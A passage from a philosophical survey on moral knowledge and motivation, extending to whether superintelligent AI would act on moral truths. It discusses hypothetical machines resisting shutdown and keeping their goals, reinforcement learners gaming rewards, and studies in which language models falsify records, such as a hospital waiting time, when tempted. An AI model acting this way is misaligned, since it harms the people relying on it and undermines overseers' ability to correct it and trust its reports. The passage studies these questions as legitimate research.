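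Justin Clarke-Doane accepts this reply, and even agrees that realism is easy to establish, but in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) he argues that it doesn't settle what to do, which is what we wanted from moral knowledge. Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five. There is another property, which he calls ought-twin, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know all the facts about both properties and still have to decide which to act on. It is true that she ought to be guided by what she ought to do, but this doesn't decide the matter, because she also ought-twin to be guided by what she ought-twin to do.

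The original Moral Twin Earth argument was about what moral words mean. Clarke-Doane's argument is about a different problem, since the visitor would still face it even if everyone in the universe used "ought" for the same property. An expert on language could tell her what the word refers to, but not whether to kill.

Clarke-Doane thinks that appealing to motivational externalism would miss the point. The visitor may be eager to act, and her difficulty is deciding what to do.

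A realist could instead say that "ought" picks out a more natural property, one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows a reply from the philosopher Matti Eklund. If one community's word for "tasty" happened to pick out food containing a certain chemical element, we wouldn't conclude that they had better taste. And if calling a property "natural" already means that we should be guided by it, that notion will have a twin too. Denying that the twin properties exist doesn't help either, because, in a remark of Blackburn's that Clarke-Doane quotes, "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it."

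McPherson and Plunkett (2024) distinguish standards that have real authority from those that are merely formal. This distinction might also help the realist, who could then say that "ought" has this authority and ought-twin lacks it. But Clarke-Doane can ask the same question about authority and authority-twin.

The most direct reply is that there is no gap, because knowing that one ought to do something is the same as having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settling" means. If it is a factual relation between knowledge and decision, it too has a twin. If it means committing oneself, the regress stops, but it stops with a commitment rather than a further piece of knowledge, as noncognitivists like Gibbard have long held.

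This argument may prove too much. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles keeps adding premises, including one that the conclusion follows, and the tortoise accepts each but still doesn't draw the conclusion. We don't infer that there are no facts about what follows from what. Drawing a conclusion is something a thinker does, and accepting more truths is no substitute for doing it. A realist can say the same about decisions. The visitor's knowledge settles what to do if she is disposed to act on what she believes she ought to do, and nothing she could learn would replace that disposition.

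This is a good defence of moral facts, but accepting it means giving up the idea that knowledge of them is enough by itself. The realist must also explain why Ana would sound weak-willed or confused, rather than like someone starting a new inquiry, if she said, "I ought to go, all things considered, but what shall I do?" Gibbard can explain this easily, because on his view she has already decided to go. A realist has to say why a belief about this one property, of all those she might have considered, should be so close to a decision.

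Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need moral knowledge to decide what to do. Someone deciding whether to help a drowning child needs to know that he is drowning, that she can help, and that he will die if she doesn't, but she needn't also know that helping would be good. Ana may likewise have picked up the heater without asking whether it was right. But these are easy cases. If Ana had had a feverish child of her own to look after that night, she might have wanted to know what she ought to do before deciding.

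## Whether a superintelligent machine would act on the moral truths it knew

Gibbard's Caligula knows all the non-moral facts, pursues his aims flawlessly and tortures people for fun. Some philosophers worry that engineers could build something like him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. We would have much less to fear from such a machine if any superintelligence would have to act well. Otherwise, a great deal depends on the goals its makers give it.

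### Any intelligence with any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals might be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might be unable to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that badly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not how likely they are.

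Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This is close to instrumental rationality, which many Humeans think is all there is to practical reason. But his argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or its workings might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

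Bostrom argues that even if anyone who fully grasps moral facts must be moved to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning but lack some faculty it needs to grasp them fully. He makes a similar point about Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he needn't be unintelligent.

A rationalist such as Nagel can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. He can say that the paperclip machine is intelligent but not fully rational, since it ignores reasons that everyone has. But the machine would still be dangerous. Bostrom focuses on intelligence because he wants to predict what machines would do, whether or not we would call them rational.

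If a machine surpassed us in virtually every domain, ethics would presumably be one of them, so it is harder to believe that the machine could fail to grasp moral facts. Suppose that it does grasp them.

### Häggström's argument

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, asks what would follow. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers an argument that runs roughly as follows:

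1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them must act on them.
4. So a superintelligence would act morally.

He calls the combination of the three premises "the Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. The premise about acting is stronger than motivational internalism, which says only that a moral judgment brings some motive. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) restates the argument with ordinary internalism, which makes the premise easier to accept but supports a weaker conclusion. As Dung notes, other motives might outweigh the moral one. A machine might have a weak motive to spare us and a much stronger one to make paperclips.

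Each premise has plenty of supporters. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65% of specialists in metaethics favoured moral realism and 41% favoured internalism. But he adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so fewer philosophers will accept both.

Even if the argument succeeds, humanity may not survive. Häggström points out that if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a moral superintelligence would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into the arrangement that feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be a human brain. Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and almost everything else is used to produce pleasure. Häggström isn't certain that the three premises are false, so he concludes that they make a catastrophe less likely but don't remove the risk.

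### Dung's reply

Dung grants the strongest form of internalism, with no exceptions, and argues that it still doesn't follow that a superintelligent machine would act on the moral truths it knew. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral knowledge will cause. Most internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give good advice without caring about any of it. They deny only that she sincerely judges acts wrong. Similarly, strong internalism allows that a machine could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine never made a sincere moral judgment, which Dung says is "not comforting."

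Someone could defend the argument by saying that a machine that makes no moral judgments must have missed some moral truths, and so isn't superintelligent. Dung would answer that what the machine lacks has nothing to do with intelligence. It might predict and explain which acts we would call wrong better than any of us could. If it lacks only the motive, calling this "ignorance" doesn't make it less capable.

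The reply works less well against a rationalist who bases internalism on the effects of moral beliefs. On Nagel's view, seeing that someone needs help can produce a new desire in a rational person. This is a claim about causes as well as words. If he is right, a machine that understood our situation might come to want to spare us. But Nagel's claim covers only rational agents, and Bostrom thinks a machine could be highly intelligent without being rational in Nagel's sense. A rationalist would need a further argument to show that it couldn't.

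### Could a machine question its own goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear a superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals. General intelligence also includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

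Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the stories that worry people, the machine works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the machine could reach some of these conclusions but not others. They would expect a more intelligent machine to be able to reflect on its goals and change them, since people sometimes do.

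Häggström argues that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals but would rarely change them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It would switch only in odd cases, for example if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered it many more if it did. Dung gives a human parallel in a summary of his article. Someone whose goal is for his football team to win has no reason, given that goal, to become a person who might join the other side.

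Häggström also says that for the Go machine, "better" just means "leads to more wins", so it would think it false that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. This seems too quick, since a machine that understood English would know that we mean something else by "better". His stronger answer is that the machine could accept that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, and still not see why it should care. Hume's sensible knave, in Railton's retelling, likewise asks why he should care about justice.

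These answers assume that deliberation always starts from goals the machine already has. Williams assumed something similar about people, and Korsgaard replied that a rational being might also have a capacity to be moved by reason itself. People seem to come to value new things for their own sake, as Hobbes did with geometry. Dung suggests that our real final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This suggestion isn't very convincing, because it leaves out most of what people care about for its own sake.

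Dung argues more convincingly that machines may get their goals differently. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and train a system to collect as much of it as possible. They can use almost any reward, including a foolish one, and some programs have learned to score points in video games by going round in circles indefinitely. In such cases, a system's skill and its goal vary independently. Dung admits that we don't know whether engineers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks using any reward they chose.

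Müller and Cannon accept that a machine might see that its goal is wrong and have no motive to change it. But they think anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it, and would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a different reason to expect intelligent machines to be ethical, which doesn't depend on internalism. He starts with how children learn. By their second year, they try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward. At three or four, they question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton thinks these abilities grow out of the same learning that teaches children about causes and other minds. To predict what people will do, a child has to represent what they want and believe, which may differ from her own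 desires and beliefs. She also has to trust others before she knows whether they are reliable, or she would learn very little from them.

He suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethically relevant features may have a common source, so that engineers couldn't easily remove one without seriously damaging the other. He cites research indicating that psychopaths have trouble with attention and impulse control, and misjudge the likely harms of their actions, even to themselves. He admits that manipulative people can do well by exploiting a community that shares knowledge, but doubts that they could build and sustain a good one.

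Dung replies that even if intelligence brings moral understanding, it need not bring moral motivation. This isn't quite fair to Railton, who uses "sensitivity" to mean a capacity to respond to ethically relevant features as well as detect them. A toddler who helps a stranger does more than notice that the stranger needs help. A better objection is that much of Railton's case rests on the benefits of cooperation, and a machine might cooperate with us only while it had something to gain. Railton hopes that a superintelligence would see that humans are more valuable "as cooperation partners than as peons or fodder", but that depends on what we would still have to offer it.

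Dung says Railton's claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since it is about how machines are likely to develop. But if Railton is right, the dangerous combinations of intelligence and goals may be possible but hard to produce. He recommends letting machines "grow up socially" as our partners in learning. This resembles his earlier proposal to arrange society so that acting morally more often serves people's own ends.

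### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to agree with Socrates, when it comes to machines, that knowing what is good leads to doing it. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In the main studies, British participants read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Some read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to have very high or very low intelligence. Others read that a breakthrough had suddenly raised Tom's or OmegaAI's intelligence from very low to superhuman.

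In the later studies, the researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. They asked separately about moral competence (such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help people and avoid harm).

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Effect of greater intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
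| 1a | 695, some of whom read about high or low morality instead | High or low intelligence | Morality: ηp² = 0.11 |
| 2a | 353 | High or low intelligence | Competence: ηp² = 0.50; motivation: ηp² = 0.16 |
| 2b | 362 | Before and after the breakthrough | Motivation: d = 1.07 for OmegaAI, 0.56 for Tom |
| 3 | 365 | Change that participants expected from the breakthrough | For OmegaAI, competence: d = 1.25; motivation: d = 0.92 |

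Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in ratings that the difference in intelligence accounts for, after setting aside variation due to the other factors in the study. Here d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and a d of 1 is large.

Participants expected intelligence to improve both competence and motivation, but competence more. In Study 3, they expected a more intelligent OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. The studies used short descriptions of imaginary agents, so they can't show whether the inference from intelligence to morality is sound. Myers and Everett think the inference is risky. More capable systems now tend to match human moral intuitions better, but largely because developers train them to.

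### What language models judge and what they do

Researchers can compare judgment and conduct directly in language models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave small open models scenarios in which breaking a norm would bring some advantage. Each model had to say which option was right for a character and, in a separate conversation, choose an option as that character.

In one scenario, Dana has to record a hospital's average emergency waiting time. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a bonus that pays for her job requires a figure below 30. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter 38 minutes. When it had to choose as Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

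In 19% of the scenarios that passed a screening, OLMo-3 usually chose an option it had judged wrong, compared with 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the temptation. The screening depended partly on how the model had acted, so these aren't rates for scenarios in general. The difference is only borderline significant, but a more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, supports it. When the model reasoned about the stakes before choosing, its choices moved back towards its judgments. But the same reasoning also moved it towards obeying a written rule when doing so harmed someone who wasn't present.

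*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. But such a gap needn't be a failure of motivation. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models making healthcare decisions judged people responsible for what had happened but declined to make them bear the cost. This gap widened when the models reasoned more, apparently because they were following a competing norm of fairness.

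People also have gaps between the values they endorse and the values their choices reflect. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared the values that ten models from 2024 and 2025 endorsed in a questionnaire with the values their choices reflected in everyday dilemmas. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests.

None of this shows whether moral knowledge can motivate by itself. Developers train language models on human writing and then usually train them further to behave well. If a model does what it judges right, the training may have produced the judgment and the conduct separately. If it doesn't, an internalist can say, as Hare said of the criminal, that the model was only reporting what people call wrong. It is also unclear whether a language model has beliefs and desires in the sense the argument from motivation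 requires.

Reblitz-Richardson's most useful comparison is between two models that different developers built from the same base, Llama 3.1. Meta's version showed a gap between its moral judgments and its choices, but the study detected none in Tulu 3, the version from the research institute Ai2. Both started with whatever moral knowledge the base model had, so the later training seems to have determined whether choice followed judgment. A Humean would expect this if the training supplied something like desires. But a rationalist can answer that the training may also have changed what the models understood.
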